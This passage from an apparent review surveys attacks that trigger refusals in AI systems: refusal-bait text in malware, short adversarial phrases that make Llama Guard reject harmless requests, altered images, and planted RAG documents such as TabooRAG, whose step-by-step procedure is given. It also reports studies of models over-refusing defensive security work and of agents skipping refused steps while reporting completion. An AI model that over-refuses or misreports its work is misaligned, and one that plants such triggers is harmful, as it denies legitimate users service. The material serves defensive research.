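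Refusal bait is not known to have defeated any named security product. BugsToday's *Russian Malware Is Trying to Attack Your AI Security Analyst* (2026) notes that public reports on GuardBreaker don't identify any model or product that it got past. But attackers are trying the technique, and tests at Talos show that text in a malware sample can influence a model. Successful attacks may be hard to notice. If a scanner fails open and doesn't record the refusal, its operator would see only that the malware got through.

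### How often models refuse legitimate security work

Models sometimes refuse security work even when nobody has planted text to trigger a refusal, because malware and questions about it resemble requests for help with an attack. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) measured these refusals using 2,390 requests from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which US student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. The organisers had approved the exercise, so the researchers counted every request as legitimate.

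They examined the responses of three models from 2024 and classed 12.2% of them as refusals. The rate was 19.5% for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 10.2% for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 6.6% for Meta's Llama 3.3. It also varied greatly with the type of work:

| Type of work | Refused (%) |
|---|---|
| Making systems harder to attack | 43.8 |
| Analysing malware | 34.3 |
| Assessing vulnerabilities | 22.7 |
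| Responding to incidents | 18.9 |
| Analysing logs | 0 |

Models refused 30.5% of requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of requests without them. But a request's overall meaning predicted refusal better than its vocabulary did. The researchers trained simple programs to predict which requests a model would refuse, and scored them on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. A program given only whether a request contained attack vocabulary or a claim of authorisation scored 0.572, while one given a numerical representation of the request's overall meaning scored 0.827. Refused requests also tended to be close in meaning to each other. The models seem to have learned to avoid a whole subject area that includes much of a malware analyst's work.

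Telling the model that the work was authorised didn't help. Requests that mentioned the competition or the defending team had a refusal rate of 21.8%, against 11.6% for the others. When a request contained both attack vocabulary and a claim of authorisation, the rate reached 50%. Campbell and colleagues suggest that models have learned to treat such claims as a warning sign because people also use them in jailbreaks. To check this, they removed the claims from the refused requests and tried again, and the overall rate for that group fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. But some of the fall may be chance, because they retried only requests that a model had already refused, so the rate could not have gone up.

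The refusal rates are probably too high. The researchers used a program that searched each response for phrases typical of refusals, and it counted vague or evasive answers as refusals. When three of the researchers read 200 responses, they classed 35% as refusals, while the program classed 50% as refusals, so they describe their rates as upper bounds.

The problem may be worst for malware analysis. One of the phrases counted as a sign of refusal was "potentially malicious", which a helpful model might also say about a suspicious file. Some of the responses counted as refusals in that category may have been correct answers.

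Still, even a much lower rate would matter for an automated system. A student who gets a refusal can reword the question or do the work by hand, but an agent may skip the step and report that it has finished. Deployers also often begin an agent's instructions by saying it is authorised to analyse threats, which the competition results suggest could make refusals more likely.

The three models are now about two years old, and newer ones are not necessarily more permissive. Vals AI's tests of Claude Fable 5 found refusals on nearly all cybersecurity questions. Cisco Talos tried 66 combinations of models and reasoning settings on security work, and Bianco reports that the higher reasoning settings sometimes led to weaker or blocked responses. With some models, an attacker may not need bait, because the malware itself is enough to cause a refusal. A refusal therefore doesn't prove that a file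 contains bait.

### Whether the safeguards or the scanners are at fault

Security specialists disagree about what to change. Some blame the safeguards, because an attacker can predict what will trigger them. The security writer Bruce Schneier brought the Hades comment to a wider audience in *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis*, Schneier (2026). He added only one sentence himself, but a reader, Clive Robinson, developed the argument in a reply. Robinson thought attackers would always be able to write text that triggers a safeguard during analysis but has no effect when the program runs. He expected an arms race like the earlier one between virus writers and antivirus companies.

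Others say safeguards put defenders at a disadvantage. Cisco Talos points out that attackers can choose models with few restrictions, or remove the safety training from a model they run themselves, while many companies depend on a cloud provider whose safeguards they can't change. It argues that security teams should control the safeguards on their own models. Bianco would let them suspend particular safeguards in authorised circumstances. Luta Security complains of "trigger-happy guardrails that shoot down defenders" and wants defenders to have broad access to capable models as fast as possible.

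The opposing view is that the scanners are badly built. Fetterman, who also works at Cisco Talos, says an AI system should always treat text inside a sample as evidence and never as an instruction. A model that did this would count the Hades comment as one more suspicious feature of the file. Juraj Janosik, who heads AI at ESET, told Markovic that companies shouldn't rely on AI analysis alone, and that some other detection methods are cheaper and more reliable. On this view, weapons text is a problem only for a company that lets one model decide whether a file is malicious.

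That is convincing for messages that tell a scanner to report a file as clean, since they work only if the model treats the file's contents as instructions. It is less convincing for refusal bait. A deployer can tell the model that the file is evidence, but the provider's classifier may block the request before the model reads it, as often happened in Jordan's tests of Claude Opus 5. The scanner's builder may be unable to prevent such a refusal, though a well-built scanner can recover from it.

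Replacing the model with an unrestricted one would solve only part of the problem. Such a model might not refuse when it read about nuclear weapons, but it could treat the comment as its user's request and start answering it, never getting to the malware. A comment saying that the file was harmless could also still mislead it. Security teams would therefore still need a scanner that keeps a file's contents separate from the scanner's instructions, and they would be running a model that anyone who broke into their systems could use to launch attacks.

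## Short phrases that make guard models reject ordinary requests

Anyone who opens one of the Hades files can see the weapons text. But a few words of near-nonsense, which a person might skim past, can also make a guard model reject almost any request that contains them. Zhang and colleagues demonstrated this in *LLM Safeguard Is a Double-Edged Sword*, first posted in October 2024 and revised in April 2025. The models they attacked are now old, so their figures describe the guard models of that time.

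The researchers mainly attacked Llama Guard, a series of guard models from Meta. Its weights (the numbers that determine what a model does) are public, so anyone can download and run it. A service gives Llama Guard a conversation and a list of forbidden subjects, and if the model labels anything unsafe, it also outputs which subject applies. The researchers also attacked three chat models, Vicuna, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, whose refusals come from their own training.

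### How the search works

The search starts from a sentence that the guard model already rejects, such as a plain request for help with a violent crime. Attaching that sentence to a harmless question makes the guard model reject the whole request, but anyone who reads the sentence will notice the attack. The rest of the search shortens the sentence and makes it harder to recognise while keeping its effect.

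In each round, a program makes altered copies of the text by replacing or deleting word pieces. It chooses replacements using the guard model's gradients, which show how a small change in the input would move the answer towards "unsafe". It then attaches each copy to a dozen harmless requests and discards any copy that gets too few of them rejected. From the rest it keeps the copy with the lowest score:

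score(a) = E(a) + 0.0001 × (length of a)² + 0.1 × (similarity of a to the starting sentence)

Here a is the phrase, its length is in characters, and E(a) measures how far the guard model is from answering "unsafe" to the harmless requests. The search therefore favors phrases that cause rejections, are short and have an innocent meaning, but length affects the score more than meaning does. Cutting a phrase from 75 characters to 30 lowers the score by about 0.47, while going from full similarity to none lowers it by only 0.1.

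That may be why the phrases often look less innocent than the method is meant to make them. In one run that Zhang and colleagues published, the search reduced an explicit request to a few ungrammatical fragments, one of which was a word for a violent crime that the search had added. When they banned a list of such words, the phrases for Llama Guard 3 grew longer but worked about as well. An earlier search method, which didn't reward brevity or innocence, produced phrases of about 179 characters, compared with 40 for the new one.

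*Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) offers a likely reason why a short phrase can be enough to trigger a rejection. Most guard models learn to predict a single word, the verdict, so training can reward them for relying on a few telling words instead of the whole text. Lek and colleagues fed test prompts to guard models a tenth at a time and recorded the estimated chance of "unsafe" after each step. The estimate often jumped from low to nearly certain when a short, unsafe-looking fragment appeared. In one example, moving the words "credit card details" within a sentence could reverse the verdict.

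### How many requests the phrases blocked

Zhang and colleagues tested the phrases on requests that were not used in the search, covering general questions, programming, maths, logic and reading comprehension. Llama Guard 3 blocked 97.4% of these harmless requests when they contained phrases made only of English words, which averaged 30 characters. The table gives the percentage blocked when the search could use any characters, except in the last column, where it could use only English words that were not on the banned list.

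| Guard model | Phrase at the end | Phrase at the start | Random position | Random position, alarming words banned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 96.3 | 68.0 | 53.5 | 39.3 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 97.2 | 92.3 | 79.6 | 64.8 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 98.8 | 94.4 | 83.5 | 81.8 |

The attack succeeded less often when the attacker could not choose where the phrase went, but its success rate on Llama Guard 3 stayed above 80%. The phrases also worked better on short requests, such as one-line questions, than on long programming tasks.

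Each new version of Llama Guard was easier to attack. In the six settings where one phrase had to work on every kind of task, the attack's average success rate rose from 72% on the first version to 88% on the second and 92% on the third. Zhang and colleagues conclude that developers had paid too little attention to false positives caused by attackers.

When the guard model rejects a request, it also has to name a forbidden subject, which can be an alarming one. In one published example, a phrase made Llama Guard 3 label a logic puzzle about assigning employees to departments as child exploitation. A service that only blocks the request would show an error, but one that keeps a record of violations could log a serious accusation against the user.

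### Attacks without access to the weights

An attacker who can only send requests and read the answers cannot use gradients to find a phrase, so the program replaces, deletes and reorders words at random and keeps the versions that work. Against Llama Guard 3, phrases found this way blocked about 85% of requests when placed at the end and 51% when placed at a random position. They blocked at most 53% of requests on GPT-3.5 and 16% on GPT-4o.

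The phrases the program found for Llama Guard 3 were only about 12 characters long. Useful replacement words were hard to find by chance, so the program mostly deleted words, which improved the score for brevity but made the phrases less successful. An attacker willing to accept a longer phrase might do better. However, the replacement words came from a list of words that searches with full access had often chosen, so the attack still depended partly on that access. It would also be conspicuous on a commercial service, because each round tried 30 altered phrases on 20 requests, or 600 queries.

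Zhang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o resisted because it reasons step by step. This is doubtful, since GPT-4o normally answers directly, unlike the reasoning models that OpenAI sells separately. It may instead have been better at recognising the fragments as noise. GPT-4o is also a chat model, so the result is weak evidence about closed guard models such as Anthropic's classifiers, which the researchers did not test.

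### Transfer between models

The researchers also took phrases tuned on Llama Guard 3 and tested them unchanged on other models. The phrases made Llama Guard 2 reject 65.8% of requests, Vicuna 54.8%, the first Llama Guard 27.8% and GPT-4o 0.7%.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that transfer works best between models with similar designs or training data. Llama Guard 2 and 3 fit this conclusion, since both come from Meta's Llama 3 family. But the phrases worked about twice as often on Vicuna as on the first Llama Guard, even though both come from the older Llama 2. Vicuna was also the easiest model to attack directly, so its transfer rate probably reflects its general weakness as well as its similarity to Llama Guard 3.

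This pattern makes it dangerous for many services to share a guard model. An attacker might need a hundred searches to target a hundred services with unrelated guard models, but would need only one if they all used Llama Guard 3. Because the model's weights are public, the attacker can run the whole search on their own computer, where no provider sees the failed attempts. They can then test the phrase on the exact model the services use before sending it to all of them.

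Services that share a guard model may still use different lists of forbidden subjects, or check the user's words before adding their own text. Zhang and colleagues did not measure how much such differences would protect against the attack. Staying on an older version of Llama Guard would help only a little, since a phrase made for version 3 still made version 2 reject about two-thirds of requests.

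Near-nonsense phrases transfer poorly between models, but text with a clear meaning can transfer better. The planted text in *From Shield to Target* imitates the layout of a safety assessment, and it transferred from one model to eight others. Plain weapons text like the Hades comment may also transfer well. A phrase tuned to one guard model is harder to recognise, but using a mix of guard models limits how widely it works.

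### How an attacker could plant a phrase

In these experiments the attacker can change the user's prompt template, the fixed text that an application adds to whatever the user types. Zhang and colleagues demonstrated the attack on a maths assistant set up in AnythingLLM, a program for building applications on language models, with Llama Guard 3 checking its requests. A user can edit the templates on a settings page or in local files, and a public database listed 46 security flaws in the program, most involving improper file access. When the template contained an attack phrase, almost every request failed.

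This assumes a lot, because an attacker who can change files on someone's computer could also delete the application or rewrite the template to mislead the user. Zhang and colleagues answer that a refusal is less conspicuous than a crash. The user may blame the provider and never look at the template. That is a plausible reason to use a phrase against one chosen victim, but breaking into computers one at a time is a slow way to disrupt many services.

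Phishing would reach more people, because users often copy templates recommended in online articles. An attacker could publish a useful template containing such a phrase, and the targeted guard model would then reject any request it checked that used the template. A phrase delivered this way has to look innocent, because people read a template before they adopt it. Once someone finds the phrase, deleting it restores the service.

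The phrase can also be in material that an agent fetches, instead of in the template. Zhang and colleagues give the example of an agent that adds a file's contents to the model's input, and *From Shield to Target* describes guard models that read everything an agent has seen, including web pages and code. Anyone who could edit one of those pages could plant a phrase there.

The success rates might be much lower there. The attacker could not choose where the phrase appeared in the combined text, and a web page can be far longer than the requests in the experiment, which had at most about 3,000 characters. The surrounding text may also weaken the phrase. In *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?*, She, Peterson and colleagues (2025) added harmless Wikipedia passages to 1,569 harmless questions and gave them to five guard models, including Llama Guard 4. The passages changed about 14% of verdicts on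 average. Only a third of these changes made a correct verdict wrong, and the rest corrected false positives. The researchers suggest that guard models associate informative text with safe content. They did not test a planted phrase, which would have to overcome that effect.

### Why two defences made filtering worse

Zhang and colleagues tried two defences that other researchers had designed against jailbreaks. One makes random changes to the request to try to break an attack phrase that depends on exact wording. The other adds text that the defender has tuned to counteract the attacker's. At best, these defences lowered the attack's success rate to about 40%.

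The defences also damaged filtering when nobody was attacking. With the second defence, and with one form of the first, the guard model caught fewer than 30% of harmful requests and rejected more than 10% of harmless ones.

Random changes to a request seem to harm chat models less than guard models. Zhang and colleagues found in *When LLM Defenses Backfire* that SmoothLLM, a defence that makes such changes, added little over-refusal on six open chat models, though it takes more computation because it processes each request several times. The effect on guard models may be greater because their verdicts can depend on a few words, and a random change can remove the words that reveal a harmful request as easily as it removes the attacker's.

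Another option is a perplexity check, which measures how improbable a text is according to a language model and so might catch near-nonsense phrases. The check would have to remove the phrase and let the rest of the request through, because rejecting the whole request would still block the user, as the attacker intended. In the same tests on chat models, a perplexity check also led to very high refusal rates on ordinary user questions.

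### Altered images that need no access to the template

In the closest successor to the phrase experiment, *The Boy Who Cried Wolf*, Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026) made small changes to harmless photographs so that guard models would label them unsafe. The attacker posts the altered photographs online and waits for people to use them, for example in an image editor that checks uploads with a guard model. The attacker doesn't have to insert the trigger into users' requests, which is the hardest step in the phrase attack, because the users do it themselves.

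The attacker doesn't know what users will ask about a picture, so the altered picture has to work with many questions. The program collects unsafe images and alters a harmless one until the guard model's internal representation of it resembles that of the collection as a whole. The attack worked 38% of the time with one unsafe image as the reference and 82% of the time with 50, probably because a larger collection captures what unsafe images have in common.

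Across four guard models, the altered pictures made 76% to 86% of realistic requests fail on one set of photographs. Each colour value could change by at most 16 steps out of 255. Shi and colleagues describe the changes as imperceptible, though a careful viewer might notice some grain. Halving the limit reduced the success rate by only a few percentage points on most of the models. The attacker could also choose which label the guard model assigned, such as violent crime, and about 80% of attempts on Llama Guard 3 Vision produced the intended one.

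Ordinary image processing helped only a little. The attack's success rate against Llama Guard 3 Vision, with the smaller image changes, fell from 78% to 71% after JPEG compression and to 61% after smoothing. Using a different guard model helped far more, since pictures made for one of the four worked on the others less than 4% of the time. Shi and colleagues attribute this to differences in the part of each model that turns an image into numbers. They point out that low transfer between models suits an attacker who runs a competing service, because the pictures would not disrupt the attacker's own guard model. They assume that the attacker has the target model's weights, whereas a search for phrases can work without them, though less well.

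Not checking images would avoid this attack but let harmful ones through. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) recommends guard models that read images as well as text, but warns that checking both rejects more harmless requests and gives attackers another way to deny service.

### False positives in newer guard models

Tests of newer text guard models, such as Llama Guard 4 and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard series, both released in 2025, mostly measure how often the models reject harmless requests that nobody has tampered with. The table gives results from Lek and colleagues, with two models from 2024 for comparison. The harmless prompts contain alarming words, as in a question about killing a mosquito. The detection score is an average over six other test sets. It combines how much harmful content a model catches with how often its warnings are right, and a perfect score is 100.

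| Guard model | Harmless prompts rejected (%) | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 5.2 | 78.1 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 6.8 | 75.8 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 19.8 | 82.8 |
| WildGuard | 23.0 | 84.8 |

A guard model with a low rejection rate on this test can still be vulnerable to attack. Llama Guard 3 rejected only about one in twenty of these prompts, yet a 30-character phrase could make it reject nearly everything. Its low rate may also come partly from leniency. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025), Llama Guard models accepted 97% to 99% of harmless prompts but caught at most 22% of harmful ones, many of which used jailbreak techniques. Qwen3Guard accepted 91% of the harmless prompts and caught 82% of the harmful ones.

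Some prompt-injection detectors, which check the material an agent reads for planted instructions, raise so many false alarms that an attacker would hardly need a special phrase. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) compares detectors' false alarms on harmless output from software tools. ProtectAI v2 flagged 30% of the outputs in one set of agent tasks. Because a task involves several outputs, stopping at every alarm would have halted 69% of the tasks. It flagged only 0.5% of ordinary web pages, so a test on web pages would have missed the problem. Two versions of Prompt Guard 2 flagged less than 1% of the tool outputs.

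Even tests that include an attacker usually assume the attacker wants to get past the guard. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) measures both missed attacks and wrongly blocked inputs, but it counts an attack as successful only if the detector labels it harmless, so attacks meant to raise an alarm don't count.

A different kind of guard model might resist short phrases better. Lek and colleagues built one that estimates how probable the whole text would be if it were safe and if it were unsafe, then compares the two:

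s(x) = log p(x | unsafe) − log p(x | safe)

The model rejects a text x when s(x) is above zero. Every word contributes to the score, so a few alarming fragments should be less able to outweigh a long harmless request. But short requests, which were the easiest to block in the phrase experiment, have fewer harmless words to offset the fragments. In the mosquito test, the model rejected 12.1% of the harmless prompts, with a detection score of 84.9, and its estimates rose more smoothly as the prompts appeared. Lek and colleagues did not test their model against a search for phrases that cause false positives.

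## Documents planted in search collections so that models refuse to answer

An attack phrase or altered photograph works only once someone puts it into a request. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the deployment does this automatically when it fetches documents from a collection. An attacker who can add a wiki article, forum post or customer review to that collection needs no access to anyone's software. Between 2024 and 2026, researchers published four methods of writing documents that block answers. The earliest used strings of almost random words. The latest produces pages that read like ordinary news or legal notices and work on models the attacker has never tested.

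### The two conditions for blocking an answer

Most RAG systems search by meaning. An embedding model turns every document into a list of numbers, and texts about similar things get similar numbers. The retriever, the part of the system that searches, does the same with the user's question and returns the documents whose numbers are closest, often the top five.

For a blocking document to work, the retriever has to return it and the model has to refuse after reading it. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Becomes a Vulnerability*, write the two conditions as:

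d ∈ R(q, K′) and G(q, R(q, K′)) ∈ Y

Here q is the question, d is the planted document, K′ is the collection with d added, R gives the documents the retriever returns, G gives the model's answer, and Y is the set of refusals. An attack's success rate is therefore the share of planted documents the retriever returns, multiplied by the share of those that cause a refusal.

Suppose a visitor asks a tourist chatbot who designed the clock tower in Harwick, an invented town. An attacker has added a page to the collection that the chatbot searches. The page opens by rephrasing the visitor's question and repeatedly mentions Harwick and its clock tower, so the retriever returns it along with four genuine pages. The rest of the page falsely reports that a court has sealed the designer's name after threats against the family. One of the genuine pages names the designer, but the model declines to repeat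 the name because it has learned not to reveal information that could put someone in danger. The planted page contains no instruction to refuse, so a filter that looks for instructions won't flag it.

### From random words to fake safety warnings

Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov (2024), in *Machine Against the RAG*, called their attack jamming. Each of their documents began with a copy of the target question so that the search would rank it as a close match. This was enough to get over 97% of the documents into the top five results. A program chose the remaining 50 word pieces by trial and error. In each round, it tried 32 random replacements for one word piece, put the question to the RAG system each time, and kept the version whose answer was closest in meaning to a chosen refusal. It could run for up to 1,000 rounds.

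On six small open models, the tuned documents blocked 28% to 73% of the questions they could otherwise answer. Some responses gave safety as the reason, and others gave a lack of information in the documents. Shafran and colleagues counted both, because either one helps an attacker hide information, as a business might with bad reviews or an employee with customer complaints. A user can check a wrong answer against the facts, but a failure to find an answer looks normal because RAG systems often fail this way.

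The documents rarely worked on models or question wordings other than the ones they were designed for. On a different small model they blocked at most 19% of questions, and on larger models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet at most 13%. Rewording the question cut their success rate to between 2% and 16%, even though the retriever usually still returned them. They were also easy to detect by their perplexity, which averaged about 291, compared with 16 for genuine documents.

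The next method, MutedRAG, replaced the random words with a plain request for something forbidden. In *Hoist with His Own Petard*, Suo, Shang and colleagues (2025) surrounded this request with instructions to respond to it instead of the user's question. The method needed no tuning against the model and blocked 65% to 97% of questions from HotpotQA, a public set whose questions combine facts from several Wikipedia articles. It was less successful on two other question sets, and with GPT-4 it blocked only about 25%.

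Suo and colleagues also showed that one document can block several questions if the attacker has a copy of the retriever. They grouped similar questions and wrote one document for each group. On HotpotQA, 785 documents made GPT-3.5 refuse about 92% of 4,232 questions, an average of about five questions per document. On the other two datasets, the average was about one question or fewer.

In *SafeRAG*, Liang, Niu and colleagues (2025) disguised an order to refuse as a safety warning. Their method, WDoS (white denial of service), plants a notice claiming that the other retrieved documents are badly distorted and that the model should therefore not answer. They reasoned that filters and models would be less likely to discard a warning because it looks important and well meant. But the notice still contains an order, which prompt-injection detectors are designed to flag.

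### How TabooRAG prepares a document

Li and colleagues' own method, TabooRAG, uses neither random words nor orders. A language model writes each document, and the attacker tests it on a stand-in RAG system before planting it anywhere. In the main experiments GPT-5.2 was the writer and DeepSeek-V3.2 was the stand-in model. The procedure for one question is:

1. The writer invents four competing documents. Two of them answer the question, perhaps wrongly, and two discuss the topic without answering it.
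2. The writer summarises the question's topic and purpose, and looks up which kinds of false account have worked on similar questions.
3. It writes a document that presents the subject as a physical danger, a source of prejudice or a legal problem, with invented details such as dates and files.
4. A stand-in retriever ranks the document against its competitors. If three or more rank higher, the writer tries again.
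5. The stand-in model answers the question from all five documents, and a judge model decides whether it refused. If it answered, the writer sees the answer and tries again.

The attacker then adds the finished document to the real collection, without having sent the target system a question. Li and colleagues allowed up to 40 attempts per question, but the average was 7.3. Without the record of earlier successes in the second step, the average rose to 18.8 and the share of questions blocked on GPT-5.2 fell from 76.3% to 46.3%.

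The record also helps weaker models write these documents. When Li and colleagues gave five other models a record that GPT-5.2 had built on a different question set, their documents' success rate rose by 8 to 14 percentage points. An attacker could therefore use a cheap model with a stronger model's record of ideas.

### How often the documents caused refusals

Li and colleagues tested TabooRAG on nine models with 200 questions from each of three public sets: HotpotQA, Natural Questions and MS-MARCO. The questions in the last two sets came from search-engine users. They planted one document per question and left out questions that a model couldn't answer even without the attack. They also screened the planted documents with Prompt-Guard-86M, Meta's small prompt-injection detector.

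After this screening, TabooRAG blocked 62.1% of questions on average, compared with 37.1% for the best rival in each of the 27 combinations of model and question set. The best rival was always PoisonedRAG or AuthChain, two methods designed to make models give wrong answers, which Li and colleagues had adapted to cause refusals. Jamming, MutedRAG and WDoS never ranked as the best rival because the detector caught most of their documents.

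The table shows results for GPT-5.2 without the screening. The first number in each pair is the percentage of planted documents that the retriever returned, and the second is the percentage of questions blocked.

| Method | Natural Questions | MS-MARCO | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jamming | 96.3 / 21.5 | 89.5 / 19.5 | 98.5 / 25.2 |
| MutedRAG | 94.4 / 5.6 | 81.7 / 2.0 | 100 / 4.6 |
| WDoS | 36.1 / 25.0 | 16.3 / 8.5 | 100 / 87.7 |
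| TabooRAG | 82.4 / 76.3 | 70.6 / 68.5 | 100 / 94.5 |

The retriever returned nearly all of MutedRAG's documents, but GPT-5.2 usually ignored the forbidden request and answered the user. Malware that relies on weapons text, like the comment in the Hades packages, may fail for the same reason, although a provider's classifier may block text that the model itself would ignore. On the two search-engine sets, the retriever missed most of WDoS's warnings. On HotpotQA it returned all of them, and GPT-5.2 refused most of the questions. The Prompt-Guard screening reduced that success to zero.

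When the retriever returned a TabooRAG document, GPT-5.2 refused more than 90% of the time, although it classed 508 of the 600 questions as far from any risky subject. The HotpotQA result rests on a small sample, because the reported percentages imply that GPT-5.2 could answer only about 65 of the 200 questions without an attack.

### Transfer to models the attacker hasn't tested

Li and colleagues also prepared a separate set of documents against each of the nine models and tested it on the other eight, using Natural Questions. Success rates on those other models ranged from 42% to 85%. Documents prepared only against Llama-3-8B, a small open model from 2024, blocked 83.3% of questions on GPT-5.2.

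The attacker needs to know somewhat more about the target than that figure suggests, because GPT-5.2 had written the documents and a model may be especially susceptible to its own writing. When the open model Qwen3-32B wrote them instead, the documents prepared against Llama-3-8B blocked 62.0% of questions on GPT-5.2, still far more than Jamming blocked on larger models. Attacks on guard models showed a similar difference, with near-nonsense phrases also transferring poorly.

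None of the nine models came from Anthropic, and the only Google model was the small open Gemma 3, so the experiments don't show how a service with a provider's classifiers around the model would respond. A classifier might not flag a legal notice about a clock tower, since the notice contains nothing about weapons or hacking, but the model itself could still refuse.

### Why one document works on many models

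Li and colleagues attribute the transfer to "alignment homogeneity", meaning that safety-trained models have learned to treat the same kinds of subject as risky and to refuse for similar reasons. A false account that leads one model to treat a question as a risk to someone's privacy would then have the same effect on most of the others. They offer three kinds of evidence, which vary in strength.

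One comes from inside the models. As a model reads a prompt, it turns it into activations, long lists of numbers that represent what it has read so far. Researchers can compare the average activations for prompts that a model refuses with those for prompts it answers, and the difference between them gives a refusal direction. In simplified form:

v = r/|r| − c/|c|

p(x) = (h(x) − h₀) · v

Here r and c are the averages for refused and answered prompts, both measured from a neutral average h₀, and h(x) is the activation for a new prompt x. Li and colleagues scale v to length 1. A higher p(x) means the model's internal state looks more like its usual state before a refusal. To find the dividing line, they measured p for 300 harmless and 100 harmful prompts on each model.

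On all five open models tested, a substantial share of the inputs containing TabooRAG documents fell on the refusal side of the boundary. MutedRAG and WDoS inputs also did so on Llama-3-8B, but on more capable models they moved towards the harmless side. This suggests that the models react to TabooRAG's documents much as they react to harmful requests. But each model has its own refusal direction, so the result doesn't show that different models refuse through the same internal mechanism.

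Li and colleagues also recorded which kinds of false account succeeded. Accounts of physical danger worked well on MS-MARCO, which has many medical and how-to questions, while accounts of legal risk worked well on HotpotQA, which has many questions about particular people or things. On MS-MARCO, the mix of successful accounts was similar across the models they tested, but this is weak support for their claim because the same writer produced all the documents with almost no randomness. It would tend to try the same kind of account first, and if that usually worked, the mix would look similar even for quite different models.

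The best evidence is that models tended to fail on the same questions. Li and colleagues took 200 question-document pairs with results from all nine models. They shuffled each model's successes and failures 10,000 times, which kept its overall failure rate but broke any link between models. In the real data, agreement between pairs of models averaged 0.249, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In the shuffled data, it was almost always between −0.020 and 0.023.

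They then used the responses of models in other families to predict whether a document would block a given model from answering. In pairs of one question the model refused and one it answered, the predictor rated the refused question as more likely to be blocked 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Vocabulary didn't explain this, since a predictor that used only the words and word pairs in the question and document did no better than guessing within a given model and question set.

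All nine models used the same retriever, so a document it missed would fail against all of them, regardless of their training. Li and colleagues avoided this problem in a larger test by using only the 330 pairs in which the retriever returned the document. In that test, a single pattern common to all nine models accounted for 36.6% of the variation in outcomes, compared with at most about 15% in random data. The pattern remained when they kept only one model per family.

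The models share a weakness, but shared safety training is only one possible cause. Some of the documents may be better written, which would make them more convincing to any competent reader. The models have also learned from much of the same public text, including many real court orders and safety notices. Researchers could test these explanations on a model with its refusal training removed. If it answered the same questions despite the planted documents, that would point to safety training, but if it also refused, the cause would more likely be something in how models weigh evidence.

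### Whether the models refused or merely doubted

Li and colleagues prompted each model to say "I don't know" if it couldn't find the answer in the documents. They counted this reply as a successful block if the model had answered the question before the attack. Some of the successes might therefore reflect ordinary doubt. For example, a careful assistant might reasonably decline to answer if one source names a designer and another says that the name is secret.

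To check, Li and colleagues reran the questions behind 212 such replies without the instruction to say "I don't know". The model refused explicitly in 206 cases, which they take as a sign that the original replies were protective refusals in different words. The test is less decisive than it looks. Their judge counted a reply as a refusal if the model declined to answer or indicated that it couldn't. If they used the same standard here, a reply saying that the sources conflict would also have counted.

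A second test gives better evidence that missing information alone doesn't explain the blocked answers. Li and colleagues added every document known to contain the answer, so the model always had it available. TabooRAG still blocked answers to 53% to 78% of the Natural Questions set, depending on the model, while the adapted PoisonedRAG fell to 12% or less. PoisonedRAG plants five documents per question and seems to work largely by crowding out the real answer. TabooRAG's documents block the answer even when the model has it, though they might do so by making the answer seem unreliable as well as by making it seem dangerous.

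Other researchers classify refusals differently. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026) labels safety refusals separately from refusals for lack of information, using a model judge that agreed with people 85% of the time. A 2025 benchmark also called *RefusalBench*, unrelated to the one on biology prompts, treats refusing on uncertain evidence as correct. If a large share of TabooRAG's successes were refusals caused by doubt about the evidence, training models to refuse less on safety grounds would not prevent those refusals, and training models to ignore doubtful evidence would make them worse at ordinary questions.

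### Refusals caused by genuine documents

Models also refuse harmless questions because of documents that nobody planted. Sullutrone, Vigliermo and colleagues (2025) tested this in *COVER* with two collections that scholars use, one of Hadith (reports about the Prophet Muhammad) and one of Talmudic texts. Both discuss subjects such as warfare, punishment and personal conduct. The researchers selected passages that Llama Guard 3 classified as unsafe, then asked 13 models to do eight kinds of task with them, such as answering questions, summarising and translating.

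Question answering caused refusals about 12% of the time on average, among the models that refused often enough to analyse. Translation caused many more. With a system prompt that stressed ethics, GPT-4o mini refused 78% of translations from the Hadith collection. The refusal rate reached 100% for some combinations of model, task and prompt. A planted document might therefore cause more refusals in a service that translates or summarises than the question-answering experiments suggest.

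These rates are on the high side because Sullutrone and colleagues asked for five answers each time and counted a refusal if any of the five answers was one. But they didn't count replies saying that the texts didn't contain the answer, which Li and colleagues would have counted as refusals. Newer models refused less often, with a sharp drop between Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, although some tasks improved less than others.

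Retrieving more passages generally lowered the refusal rate, but retrieving more unsafe passages raised it. *Steering Over-refusals Towards Safety in Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025) reports the same effect of harmful passages on Llama-3-8B. The model rarely refused harmless questions when all the passages were harmless, but refused much more often as the number of harmful passages grew. An attacker who plants a blocking document exploits this tendency. Deployers may already have seen it in their own collections, and may attribute a new refusal to it.

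### Defences

Li and colleagues tested six defences against TabooRAG, with GPT-5.2 as the target. The table gives the percentage of questions blocked.

| Defence | Natural Questions | MS-MARCO | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.3 | 68.5 | 94.5 |
| Reword the question before searching | 74.1 | 43.8 | 95.4 |
| Remove retrieved passages that look like prompt injection | 76.9 | 71.2 | 83.1 |
| Remove retrieved passages that don't fit the question | 71.3 | 66.7 | 78.5 |
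| Check whether the documents support the refusal | 75.9 | 66.0 | 93.8 |
| Reject implausible uploads | 75.0 | 64.7 | 92.3 |
| Reject uploads that resemble fake news | 53.7 | 67.3 | 76.9 |

No defence worked well on all three sets. Rewording helped on MS-MARCO. The fake-news classifier helped on the other two, perhaps because their planted documents looked more like news than those written for MS-MARCO's varied questions. Removing passages sometimes made results slightly worse, since the filter could discard a genuine passage and leave the planted one. A perplexity check doesn't help, because TabooRAG's documents read as naturally as genuine ones.

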